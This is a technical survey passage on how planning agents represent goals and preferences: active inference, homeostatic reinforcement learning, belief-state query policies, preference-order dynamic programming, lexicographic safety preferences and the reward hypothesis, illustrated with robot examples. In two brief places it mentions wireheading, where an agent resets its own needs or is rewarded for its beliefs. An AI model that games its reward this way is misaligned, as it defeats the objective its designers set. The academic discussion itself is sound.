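### The dispute over the information term

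An ordinary planner would also read the panel, even without a bonus for learning. The optimal planner for a partially observable problem calculates what it would do after each possible reading, and finds that reading the panel raises its expected score from −0.92 to −0.22, a gain of 0.69. This gain equals the information term only by coincidence. If the desired probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, reading the panel would raise the expected score by about 0.20, but the information term would still be 0.69.

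Millidge and colleagues ask where the information term comes from. Its supporters had presented it as a natural consequence of minimising free energy into the future, and as an advantage over methods that simply add an exploration bonus. Millidge and colleagues extend the usual free energy to future observations in what they consider the most direct way. The resulting quantity contains the same term with the opposite sign, so an agent that minimised it would seek its preferred observations while learning as little as possible. Subtracting the expected information gain from this quantity gives the expected free energy. They conclude that the curiosity is built into the definition of expected free energy, though they don't dispute that it is useful.

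They also propose making the predicted future as similar as possible to the desired one, an objective that does lead to information seeking. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) generalises this to objectives that match the whole distribution of observations to the desired distribution. These produce an information term, while objectives that only maximise the expected log-probability of observations under the desired distribution do not.

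Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the formula as given and asks how well an agent using it would do. A planner that considers only fixed sequences of actions can't plan to respond to what it will observe, so without an information term it assigns no value to the panel. Wei proves an upper bound on how far this planner falls short of the optimal one, and a smaller upper bound for a planner that adds the information term. On this account, the term substitutes for planning how to use future observations.

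The result gives a smaller upper bound on the shortfall, which does not guarantee a smaller shortfall. The proof also assumes that the preferences are strong enough to outweigh the attraction of learning, and that every action along the way yields an information gain of at least 2, but reading the panel yields 0.69. Wei describes the assumptions as conservative and notes that the planners hardly differ when little is left to learn.

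The information term is harder to justify when the planner can already look ahead. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) find that standard active inference can choose optimally in partially observable problems when planning one step ahead, but not further. A recursive version called sophisticated inference can do so over any finite number of steps. It takes future belief updates into account, but Wei points out that it still includes the information term, so the agent may collect more information than is worthwhile for the task.

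The weight the robot gives to information depends on the scale of the preferences. If $\tilde P(o)$ is proportional to $e^{\lambda u(o)}$, the weight of information relative to utility is $1/\lambda$, so an agent with a very large $\lambda$ cares almost only about utility. Multiplying a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function by a positive number changes no choices, but here it changes how much utility the robot will give up for information.

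Supporters have since answered the charge that the formula has no derivation by providing one. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, show that planning by expected free energy can be a case of ordinary free-energy minimisation if the agent's model includes suitable "epistemic priors". *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) combines these priors with a correction that penalises plans that rely on luck. But the agent seeks information because of the priors, so a critic can still ask why an agent should have them.

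### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

A homeostatic agent values its bodily condition. In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that outcomes are rewarding because they relieve needs dominated the study of motivation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this idea into a reward for a learning agent. The internal state $H_t$ lists variables such as temperature and glucose level, each with a set point $h_i^*$. Drive is the distance from the set points, and reward is the fall in drive:

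$$D(H_t) = \Bigl(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n\Bigr)^{1/m}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1}).$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ control how steeply drive rises with deviation. When both are 2, drive is the ordinary straight-line distance.

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. Its drive is $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$. A meal that supplies 4 units of food reduces the drive to 3, so its reward is 2. If the animal were hungry but not thirsty, the same meal would reduce the drive from 4 to 0, and its reward would be 4. If the animal needed nothing, the meal would push it past the set point, and the reward would be −4. A learning algorithm uses these rewards to update the value of each action in each combination of internal and external conditions, and the agent tends to choose actions with higher values.

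With $n > m > 1$, large deviations are disproportionately bad, which makes the agent risk-averse. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent chose between two compartments that supplied the same amount of food on average, and learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply.

The agent can also act before it has any deficit. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, rats received ethanol after a distinctive cue. The ethanol lowered their body temperature at first, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day they got the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up after the cue reduced the deviation that followed. This shows that the model can produce the pattern, but not that rats compute a drive.

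The reward has an odd property if the agent doesn't discount the future. Over $T$ steps, every intermediate drive appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = (D_0 - D_1) + (D_1 - D_2) + \dots + (D_{T-1} - D_T) = D_0 - D_T.$$

Only the starting and final drives affect the total reward. An animal whose drive goes from 5 to 3 to 0 collects rewards of 2 and 3, while one whose drive goes from 5 to 9 to 0 collects −4 and 9. Both totals are 5, so the animal is indifferent between recovering steadily and nearly starving before eating.

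Discounting breaks the tie. If each reward counts for 0.9 times as much as it would have one step earlier, the steady path is worth $2 + 0.9 \times 3 = 4.7$ and the other is worth $-4 + 0.9 \times 9 = 4.1$. In general, for a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and a path that ends at the set point,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\gamma^t D_{t+1}.$$

The starting drive is fixed, so maximising discounted reward is the same as minimising discounted deviation from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals discount future rewards for this reason, since seeking reward without discounting wouldn't keep them stable. But the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. An agent that minimised the sum of the drives would avoid the path through 9 without discounting.

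The path can also matter for practical reasons. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which uses the same kind of reward, describes agents with vulnerable bodies, whose internal state affects how well they can look after themselves. A starving animal, for example, may never reach the feast, so the telescoping sum makes the agent indifferent only between paths it can complete.

Some researchers see homeostatic rewards as a safer target for AI systems, with less incentive for extreme actions, because the total undiscounted reward can't exceed the starting drive. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies how an agent can still wirehead by resetting its needs directly.

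Even an animal's ordinary rewards depend on an estimate. Keramati and Gutkin propose that, because digestion is slow, animals use taste and smell to predict how far food or water will reduce the drive. This fits an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that put the same amount directly in their stomachs. It would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes like food but has no calories.

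### Belief-state query preferences

Belief-state query preferences are about what an agent does when it has certain beliefs, and they come from a user. Bramblett and Srivastava (2024), in *Belief-State Query Policies for Planning With Preferences Under Partial Observability*, introduce them with a robot on a spaceship. The link between robot and ship has failed, and the robot doesn't know which of the two is broken. The user would rather risk an unnecessary repair to the robot than one to the ship, so she gives these instructions:

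- If it is very likely that the robot is broken, repair the robot.
- Otherwise, if it is very likely that the ship is broken, repair the ship.
- Otherwise, wait.

The robot's belief state is a probability distribution over possible states of the world. A query compares a probability in the belief state with a threshold, as in $P(\text{robot broken}) > \Theta_1$. The user doesn't say how likely "very likely" is, so the planner has to choose $\Theta_1$ for the robot and $\Theta_2$ for the ship. Once both thresholds are fixed, the robot takes a reading, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule and carries out the first instruction whose condition holds. Each step costs 1 until the robot reaches the repair station for whatever is actually broken, so the planner looks for the thresholds with the lowest expected cost.

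The goal is defined over the true state of the world because rewarding the robot for its beliefs could lead to wireheading. The robot's beliefs only determine which instruction applies.

The infinitely many possible thresholds produce only finitely many different results. Suppose the robot starts out 50% confident that it is broken, and its sensor is right 60% of the time. After one reading, its confidence is either 60% or 40%. Thresholds of 0.51 and 0.59 lead to the same action at all three levels of confidence, so they have the same expected cost. Over this short horizon, thresholds fall into four ranges that can give different results, which are below 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.5, from 0.5 to 0.6, and 0.6 or above.

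More readings produce more possible beliefs, but there are still only finitely many histories if the horizon is finite and there are finitely many actions and observations. Each pair of thresholds determines which of these histories can occur, a set that Bramblett and Srivastava call a braid. Thresholds with the same braid have the same expected cost, and the braids divide the space of thresholds into a finite number of regions. Expected cost is therefore piecewise constant and can change only at the boundaries between regions, so the planner needs to evaluate only one point in each region.

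This search can still be hard. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon, and the best ones may be far apart. One version of the spaceship problem had two separate local optima, so a method that only moved to better thresholds could get stuck at the wrong one. The paper's algorithm, Partition Refinement Search, starts with all the thresholds in one region. It repeatedly picks a region, tries random thresholds from it in a simulated run, and splits the region into thresholds that could have produced that run's history and thresholds that could not. The probability that it returns the best region approaches 1 as the number of samples grows.

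Bramblett and Srivastava tested the algorithm on the spaceship and three other problems: changing lanes before a merger, collecting rock samples, and visiting a bank and then a shop in a partly unsafe city. It had 25 minutes per problem and a horizon of 100 steps. It reached the goal more than 95% of the time on three of the problems and 72% of the time on the spaceship, where the goal is unreachable in the quarter of cases in which nothing is broken. Compared with random thresholds in the same instructions, the algorithm had a 15% higher goal rate on the lane problem, at a fifth of the expected cost. On two others, its goal rate was 60% higher, at a third of the cost.

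The results show that the choice of thresholds matters a great deal. They don't show how much is lost by following the instructions instead of planning without restrictions, or whether real users could write good instructions. The paper leaves eliciting preferences from users to future work.

### Beyond a change of domain

Homeostatic reinforcement learning changes only what the utility function applies to. The reward of a meal varies with hunger, but the drive function that determines this reward is fixed. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes homeostatic regulation as maximising an expected utility that falls with distance from the set point, and proves that Keramati and Gutkin's reward is exactly what turns this into a standard reinforcement-learning problem. However, *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions an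 extension in which a separate sub-agent learns to satisfy each need and the sub-agents compete to choose the action, so they need not have a common drive.

The preference term in active inference is likewise an ordinary utility function over observations, but the information term can change which option the agent prefers. Suppose the warmth-seeking robot can enter a room that is always warm or a corridor that is warm 80% of the time, at random, and that it senses the temperature without error. The room has an expected free energy of 0.22. The corridor has a preference score of −0.50, but it also has an information gain of 0.50 because the robot learns whether it is warm or cold this time. Its expected free energy is therefore 0, and the robot prefers it to the room because that value is lower.

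No utility function over observations can produce this choice. The robot's preference order is complete and transitive, but it violates independence, which requires a robot that prefers warm to cold to prefer certain warmth to any gamble between them. However, Wei shows that the agent maximises a sum of fixed rewards defined on its beliefs and actions. A utility function over observations alone therefore cannot represent active inference, but one that also takes the agent's beliefs as input can.

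The online essay *On Goal-Models* suggests a looser version of the idea, in which a goal is represented as a model of how the agent wants the world to be. For example, an architect may have a detailed vision of a cathedral without being able to score every other cathedral, or to choose between different chances of getting two of them. One commenter adds that a goal-model may yield only a partial or approximate ordering. The essay describes the idea as inchoate and has no planning procedure comparable to those of the three models.

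Belief-state query preferences do go beyond a fixed utility function while the thresholds are open. To see this, simplify the instructions to "repair the robot if the chance that it is broken exceeds $\Theta$; otherwise repair the ship". Suppose there are two equally likely readings. After the first, the robot is broken with probability 0.6 and the ship with probability 0.75. After the second, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.25. There are four possible policies:

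| Policy | After first reading | After second reading | Chance of repairing something broken | Thresholds that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | robot | robot | 0.5 | below 0.4 |
| B | ship | ship | 0.5 | 0.6 or above |
| C | robot | ship | 0.425 | from 0.4 to just below 0.6 |
| D | ship | robot | 0.575 | none |

D works best, but it breaks the user's rule because it repairs the robot when it is less likely to be broken but not when it is more likely to be. The user's preferences therefore rank A and B above C and exclude D.

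Suppose a utility function assigned a number to every trajectory, where a trajectory includes the robot's readings, beliefs and actions. A and B together contain the same four combinations of reading and repair as C and D together, so the expected utilities of A and B must have the same sum as those of C and D. If C is worse than both A and B, then D must be better than both. No utility function over trajectories can rank the policies as the user does, because whether "repair the robot at 40%" is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done at 60%, in a history that did not occur.

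If the user fixed the threshold, the planner could check each action separately, and a large enough penalty for every breach would reproduce her preferences. When the threshold is open, the planner has to limit its search to policies that some threshold could produce and choose the one with the lowest cost.

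## When a ranking without numbers is enough to find an optimal plan

A planner without a utility function can still find a best policy if its preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions. It starts with the last decision and keeps the action whose lottery is at least as good as every alternative. It then works back to the first decision in the same way. This method, called dynamic programming, normally uses numerical values, but in 1974 L. G. Mitten published a version that uses only a preference order.

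Colaço Carr and colleagues extended the idea in 2023. Developers train robots and language models on people's comparisons between outcomes, and the existing guarantees for such training assumed that a hidden reward function generates the comparisons. They describe Mitten's model as needing separate preferences for each state, between policies for the rest of the task. Their own model needs only one order over lotteries on trajectories, which is closer to the comparisons people give.

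### The Direct Preference Process

Their model, the Direct Preference Process, has a finite set of observations, a finite set of actions and a fixed number of steps $T$. The probability of each observation may depend on the current action and everything that happened before it. A relation $\succsim$ on lotteries over trajectories replaces the reward function.

A history is attainable if some policy reaches it with positive probability. As before, $D^{\pi}(h)$ is the lottery over trajectories that results from starting at history $h$ and following policy $\pi$. The policy $\pi$ is optimal if

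$$D^{\pi}(h) \succsim D^{\pi'}(h) \quad \text{for every attainable history } h \text{ and every policy } \pi'.$$

This definition is demanding because the policy must be best after every attainable history, including those it would avoid. The lotteries are over whole trajectories, so what happened before $h$ can affect the comparison, even though it is the same for every policy.

### A complete order with no optimal policy

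Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that has two observations, here called green and red, and two actions, wait and beep. The agent first sees green, and after each action it sees green or red with equal probability, whichever action it took.

The agent ranks lotteries by a score. If every trajectory in a lottery begins with green, wait, green, the score is the expected number of beeps. For any other lottery, the score is minus the expected number of beeps. Every lottery has a score, so the order is complete and transitive.

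At the start, no policy can guarantee that the next observation will be green, so beeping lowers any policy's score. The best policy never beeps and scores 0. A policy that beeps after the history green, wait, green scores −0.5, because that history occurs half the time. But once the agent has waited and seen green, every trajectory that is still possible begins with that history, so beeping now scores 1 and waiting scores 0. Under the policy that was best at the start, the agent waits here, so no policy is best at both points.

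The order violates weak independence. The agent prefers a beep to no beep after the sequence "green, wait, green". If you mix both options with a trajectory that begins "green, wait, red", beeps become bad and the preference reverses.

This order is artificial, but more familiar preferences cause the same trouble. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that wants a high total reward but dislikes variance. It receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Suppose it ranks lotteries by the mean minus four times the variance. Its best plan is to choose the opposite of what it received, which makes the total exactly 1 and scores 1. Always choosing 1 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores only 0.5. But once the agent has received a 1, no uncertainty remains, so it prefers a total of 2 to a total of 1.

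Bowling and colleagues use this case to show that the best policy may have to depend on past events. They attribute the problem to an axiom about rewards over time and suggest adding information to the state. The agent could then carry out its original plan, but the agent would still prefer to abandon it after receiving a 1, because the order itself violates weak independence.

### Why weak independence is enough

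Colaço Carr and colleagues call weak independence "consistency", independence "convexity" and continuity "interpolation". Their main theorem concerns an order that is complete and satisfies weak independence on lotteries over attainable trajectories. For any such order, some optimal policy exists that never randomises. The theorem also gives a test for optimality. Let $D^{\pi}(h \cdot a)$ be the lottery that results from taking action $a$ after $h$ and following $\pi$ from then on. If

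$$D^{\pi}(h) \succsim D^{\pi}(h \cdot a)$$

for every attainable history $h$ before the last step and every action $a$, then $\pi$ is optimal. So if no change of a single action is an improvement, no change of the whole policy is either.

The proof relies on the fact that replacing parts of a mixture with lotteries that are at least as good never makes the mixture worse. We can show this by replacing one part at a time. Weak independence applies with the rest of the mixture as the third lottery, so each replacement gives a mixture at least as good as the one before. By transitivity, the final mixture is at least as good as the original.

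The rest is an induction that runs backwards through time. At the end of the task there is nothing left to choose, so every policy is equally good. Now suppose that $\pi$ is best after every attainable history of length $t+1$, and let $h$ be an attainable history of length $t$. Let $a^*$ be the action that gives the best lottery when the agent follows $\pi$ afterwards. For any other policy $\pi'$,

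$$
\begin{aligned}
D^{\pi'}(h) &= \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h) \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi'}(h \cdot (a,o)) \\
&\precsim \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h) \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, D^{\pi}(h \cdot (a,o)) \\
&= \sum_a \pi'(a \mid h)\, D^{\pi}(h \cdot a) \\
&\precsim D^{\pi}(h \cdot a^*) \ \precsim\ D^{\pi}(h).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces what $\pi'$ does later with what $\pi$ does later, which is at least as good by assumption. The fourth line replaces every action with $a^*$. Both steps use the fact about mixtures. The last comparison holds because $\pi$ passes the test. So $\pi$ is also best after histories of length $t$, and repeating the argument extends this back to the start.

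To build an optimal policy, the planner starts with the longest histories and works backward, picking after each history an action $a^*$ that is at least as good as all the others. Completeness ensures that such an action exists. If the order is incomplete, there may be none.

Bellman's equation, the usual basis of dynamic programming, is a special case. Suppose the agent ranks lotteries by expected total reward, and let $V_{\pi}(h)$ be the expected reward from $h$ onwards. Rewards collected before $h$ appear on both sides of the test and cancel, which leaves

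$$V_{\pi}(h) \ \ge\ r(h) + \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, V_{\pi}(h \cdot (a,o)) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The left side is an average of the right sides, weighted by how often $\pi$ takes each action, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. It must therefore equal the largest:

$$V_{\pi}(h) = \max_a \Bigl( r(h) + \sum_o \rho(o \mid h,a)\, V_{\pi}(h \cdot (a,o)) \Bigr).$$

The theorem guarantees a best policy, but finding it can take a lot of computation. With two observations and two actions, a task of 20 steps has about two trillion trajectories. A real agent has to summarise its history in a limited set of features, such as the last few observations. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that a policy based on features can be optimal if, at each time step, all attainable histories with the same features share a best action. They also give two conditions that are easier to check. The first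 is that the preferences depend only on how often each combination of feature and action occurs, though some times may count more than others. The second is that the current features and action determine the probabilities of the next observation and, together with that observation, determine the next features. They call the second a strong assumption.

Other researchers have also based dynamic programming on orders. In *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space*, Stachurski and Peng (2025) treat each policy as an operator on an ordered space. They prove that optimal policies exist and that the major algorithms converge for several kinds of problem, including some with risk-sensitive preferences or nonlinear discounting. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) defines Bellman operators using preorders on rewards and on statistics that summarise them. Both works order the quantities a planner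 computes, so they don't replace an account of which preferences over lotteries an agent may have.

### Unacceptable risks

Some orders meet the conditions of the theorem even though no reward function expresses them. One example is the agent that treats an event $E$ as an unacceptable risk. Let $u$ be an ordinary utility function on trajectories, and let $\beta$ be a negative number below every value of $u$. The agent ranks each lottery $A$ by

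$$\varphi(A) = \begin{cases} \text{the expected value of } u & \text{if } A(E) = 0,\\ \beta e^{A(E)} & \text{if } A(E) > 0, \end{cases}$$

where $A(E)$ is the probability of the event. Any lottery with some risk scores below $\beta$, and therefore below every safe lottery. Among risky lotteries, a lower risk is better. This is why $\beta$ has to be negative: with a positive $\beta$, a higher chance of disaster would give a higher score.

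Suppose the drinks robot treats scalding Sam as unacceptable. Cappuccino has utility 1, black coffee 0.5 and no drink 0. The robot can make black coffee, or it can heat milk, which boils one time in ten and otherwise comes out warm. It can then serve the cappuccino or throw it away, and serving boiling milk might scald Sam. The planner starts with the last decision. It is best to serve the cappuccino if the milk is warm and throw it away if the milk is boiling, because even a tiny chance of scalding Sam is worse than no drink. Heating milk therefore gives a 90% chance of cappuccino and a 10% chance of no drink, with no risk of scalding Sam. Its expected utility is 0.9, so the robot prefers it to black coffee.

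The order satisfies weak independence but not independence. Suppose the kettle has a fault that scalds Sam 1% of the time, whatever the robot does. Every policy that adds no further risk scores $\beta e^{0.01}$, so at the start the robot is indifferent between serving a good cappuccino and throwing it away. Once the kettle has worked safely, the robot strictly prefers serving the cappuccino. The theorem still yields a sensible policy because an optimal policy must be best after every attainable history. A planner that compared policies only at the start could choose to throw the cappuccino away.

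### Tie-breaking and lexicographic preferences

The other example in *Conditions on Preference Relations* avoids this indifference. The agent has two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. It prefers the lottery with the higher expected $u_1$, and uses expected $u_2$ only to break ties. Orders like this are called lexicographic because dictionaries also sort words by the first letter that differs. If $u_1$ measures safety and $u_2$ the quality of the drink, the robot with the faulty kettle chooses the best drink among the plans with the lowest risk.

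This order fully satisfies independence. Like the order with an unacceptable risk, it violates continuity because no mixture of cappuccino and scalding Sam is exactly as good as black coffee.

A single reward, $M u_1 + u_2$, where $M is very large, can only approximate the order. If $M$ is 1,000, the robot will accept an extra 0.05% chance of scalding Sam for a drink that is better by 1. A larger $M$ reduces the risk the robot will accept but never to zero, so for every $M$ the reward ranks some lotteries wrongly.

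In a particular finite task, however, a large enough $M$ will produce an optimal policy. The task has only finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest non-zero difference in risk between them, and $M$ can be large enough for that difference to outweigh any difference in drinks. Although no single reward ranks every lottery correctly, a reward can therefore still produce optimal behaviour in one known environment. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, likewise accept that a simpler reward may suffice when the environment is known and fixed.

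Shakerinava and colleagues start from a theorem that Melvin Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, expected utility still represents them, but each utility is a list of numbers compared lexicographically. Hausner's theorem does not fix the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough if there is a single level of catastrophe. They assume that any chance of the catastrophe makes a lottery worse than every safe one, and that continuity holds among safe lotteries. Safe outcomes then have utility $(0, u')$, where $u'$ is an ordinary utility, and the catastrophe has utility $(-1, 0)$, so the expected value of the first number is minus the probability of catastrophe.

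They also extend this to tasks with many steps. Suppose preferences about the future do not depend on past events. If $e$ is an event that doesn't end the task and $\tau$ is what follows, then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \bigl(u_1(\tau),\ (1 + u_1(\tau))\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau)\bigr).$$

The factor $1 + u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the future is safe, so the reward for $e$ counts only if no catastrophe follows. With suitable discounting, a finite problem of this kind has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, never randomises and depends only on the current state. These are the main properties of ordinary optimal policies, and they do not rely on continuity.

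These properties can fail when a limit on total risk or resource use replaces the priority on safety. Suppose a plan may use at most one unit of energy on average. Fetching coffee from the kitchen has value 2 and uses one unit, while fetching it from a distant café has value 4 and uses two. Sam asks for coffee on half of all days. Before the robot knows whether Sam will ask, the best allowed plan is to go to the café if Sam asks, which uses one unit on average. Once Sam has asked, the café trip would use two units and break the limit, so the robot should go to the kitchen.

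Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constrained problems violate both independence and continuity. Planners usually evaluate constrained policies only from the agent's starting point. A best policy can exist in that narrower sense, but it may have to randomise and may depend on the starting point.

Lexicographic preferences have a practical weakness, which is that exact ties are rare. A robot that estimates risks from data will almost always find some tiny difference between two plans, so the quality of the drink will almost never matter. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published an algorithm in 2015 that allows each objective some slack. But a rule that treats two plans as tied whenever their risks are close can make preferences cyclic. Suppose differences in safety of up to half a percentage point count as ties. Cappuccino is 99.0% safe, black coffee 99.4% and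 tea 99.8%. The robot then follows Sam's taste and prefers cappuccino to black coffee and black coffee to tea, but it prefers tea to cappuccino because tea is 0.8 points safer. The relation is no longer a preference order, and the robot is open to the same money pump as the stamp collector.

### When an order can be written as summed reward

Most planning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, one for each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected value of such a sum. Bowling and colleagues investigated exactly what the hypothesis requires of an agent's preferences.

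The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions already give a reward of a kind. They provide a utility $u$ for every history, and the reward for a step $t$ after history $h$ can be defined as the change in utility:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole trajectory, apart from a constant. But each reward can depend on everything that has happened so far, so an agent may need to remember its whole history to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

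Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, identify the condition that makes the difference. Preferences are memoryless if adding the same past to two lotteries over futures never changes their ranking. In that case $u(t \cdot L)$ and $u(L)$ represent the same preferences over futures $L$. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is unique up to positive scaling and shifting, so

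$$u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L),$$

where $m(t)$ is positive. Each step contributes a reward and multiplies the value of everything that follows. To get a plain sum, the multiplier has to be 1 at every step, which requires stronger conditions on preferences:

| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|
| None | any function of the whole trajectory |
| Memorylessness: the past does not change how futures rank | $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$ for step $t$ followed by $\tau$ |
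| Additivity: the past does not change how much better one future is than another | $r(t) + u(\tau)$ |
| Path-obliviousness: only the start and end states matter | $\phi(\text{end}) - \phi(\text{start})$ |

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess and tennis as examples of path-oblivious goals, since only the final result counts. In gymnastics and diving, how the athlete performs also matters. A homeostatic agent's undiscounted reward is also path-oblivious, because its total depends only on the starting and final drives.

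Bowling and colleagues reach a similar result with an axiom they call temporal $\gamma$-indifference. For any step $t$ and any lotteries $A$ and $B$ over histories, it requires

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t \cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A,$$

with $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. Taking expected utilities and rearranging gives

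$$u(t \cdot A) - \gamma(t)\,u(A) = u(t \cdot B) - \gamma(t)\,u(B).$$

The left side is therefore the same for every lottery $A$, and this constant is the reward $r(t)$. Under the axiom, placing $t$ before two futures multiplies the difference in their values by $\gamma(t)$. If $\gamma(t)$ is 1 and two futures are equally likely, the agent doesn't care which of them $t$ delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have a Markov reward with discounts of this kind if and only if they satisfy the new axiom and the original four.

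The result helps explain earlier counterexamples to the reward hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, and gives efficient algorithms for recognising them. In one such task, the agent must take different actions in two states, but either action can go with either state. A robot has a similar goal if it should give Sam different drinks in the morning and afternoon. Whether coffee is the better afternoon drink depends on what Sam had earlier, so the preference is not memoryless. Including the morning's drink in the state solves the problem.

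Another counterexample ranks two policies differently although they differ only in what they do in a state that neither ever reaches. The policies produce the same lottery, so Bowling and colleagues don't count this ranking as a goal. Their result therefore depends on defining goals as preferences over what happens. By this definition, the spaceship user's rule about repair thresholds is not a goal, because it ranked policies partly by what they would have done in other circumstances.

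### Several objectives with different discounts

An agent that combines objectives may need memory even if each objective has a Markov reward. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of work has reward 0.3, and each day of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. A day of play has reward 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. The agent adds the two objectives.

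On the first day, the agent values playing today at 0.5 and working today at 0.3, but playing tomorrow at only 0.25 and working tomorrow at 0.27. The best plan is therefore to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.20, compared with 3.00 for working from the start and 1.00 for playing forever. But if the agent repeats this calculation every morning, it will always decide to play today and start work tomorrow. It ends up playing forever, although it values this less than never playing.

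Pitis proves that the problem is general. He assumes that the preferences for each objective, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and are dynamically consistent, meaning that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. He also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two options if they rank equally under every objective. A theorem by John Harsanyi then implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the separate values, with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$.

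Suppose two continuations differ in value tomorrow by $\Delta_1$ for one objective and $\Delta_2$ for the other. If we discount each objective separately and then combine them with fixed weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the difference today is $w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1 + w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2$. If we combine them first and then apply a common discount $\gamma$, it is $\gamma(w_1\Delta_1 + w_2\Delta_2)$. The two results must be equal for every $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, which is possible only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$, so no fixed weights will work if the objectives have different discounts.

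Pitis proposes making the weights depend on history by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount at every step. After the first day, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working forever from then on is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$, while playing once more and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.7 = 2.68$. The agent now prefers to start work, as it planned. It only has to remember one extra number for each objective, rather than its whole history.

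A Direct Preference Process would avoid the procrastination in the same way. Its order ranks whole trajectories, so an agent with the first day's preferences would still value play on the second day at 0.25. Backward induction over any finite number of days therefore gives the plan of playing once and then working. The procrastinator fails because it replaces this order every morning with a new one, in which play has its full weight again.

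## Partial orders: where they come from and how sets of utility functions represent them

Backward induction relies on completeness, but von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it "very dubious" whether completeness should be treated as valid (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). Without completeness, an agent's preferences form a partial order, which a set of utility functions can often represent.

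### Three sources of incompleteness

Some preferences are missing only because nobody has asked about them. In *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, Boutilier (1994) points out that finding a user's full ranking takes at least as many questions as there are possible outcomes, and twenty yes-or-no features give more than a million outcomes. He has the agent assume that the user has no preferences beyond those she has stated. This works for things she doesn't care about, but if she forgot to mention a preference, the agent wrongly treats the outcomes as tied.

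Other gaps would remain no matter how many questions you asked, because the person's values have no common scale. Suppose Sam wants an evening drink that is enjoyable and lets him sleep well. Coffee scores 3 for enjoyment and 0 for sleep, camomile tea scores 0 and 3, and decaf scores 1 and 1. If Sam has no rate for trading enjoyment against sleep, one drink is better than another only if it scores at least as high on both and higher on one. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) gives the example of choosing a car by price, fuel efficiency, safety and style. Groups whose members want different things also lack a common scale.

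It can be hard to tell whether someone lacks a common scale or has one that nobody has measured. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) represents separate values as components of a reward and learns from demonstrations how much weight each agent gives them. The method assigns weights to every agent, so it would also assign them to a person who has none.

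An agent's beliefs can also be too imprecise for it to rank gambles. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) gives the agent a set of probability distributions, and the agent prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under all of them. Suppose the drinks robot knows only that the chance of sour milk is between 10% and 40%. If a good cappuccino is worth 1, black coffee 0.7 and no drink 0, making cappuccino is worth between 0.6 and 0.9, so the robot can't rank it against black coffee. Evidence can make such gambles comparable. If it narrows the range to between 10% and 20%, making cappuccino is worth at least 0.8, so the robot prefers it to black coffee.

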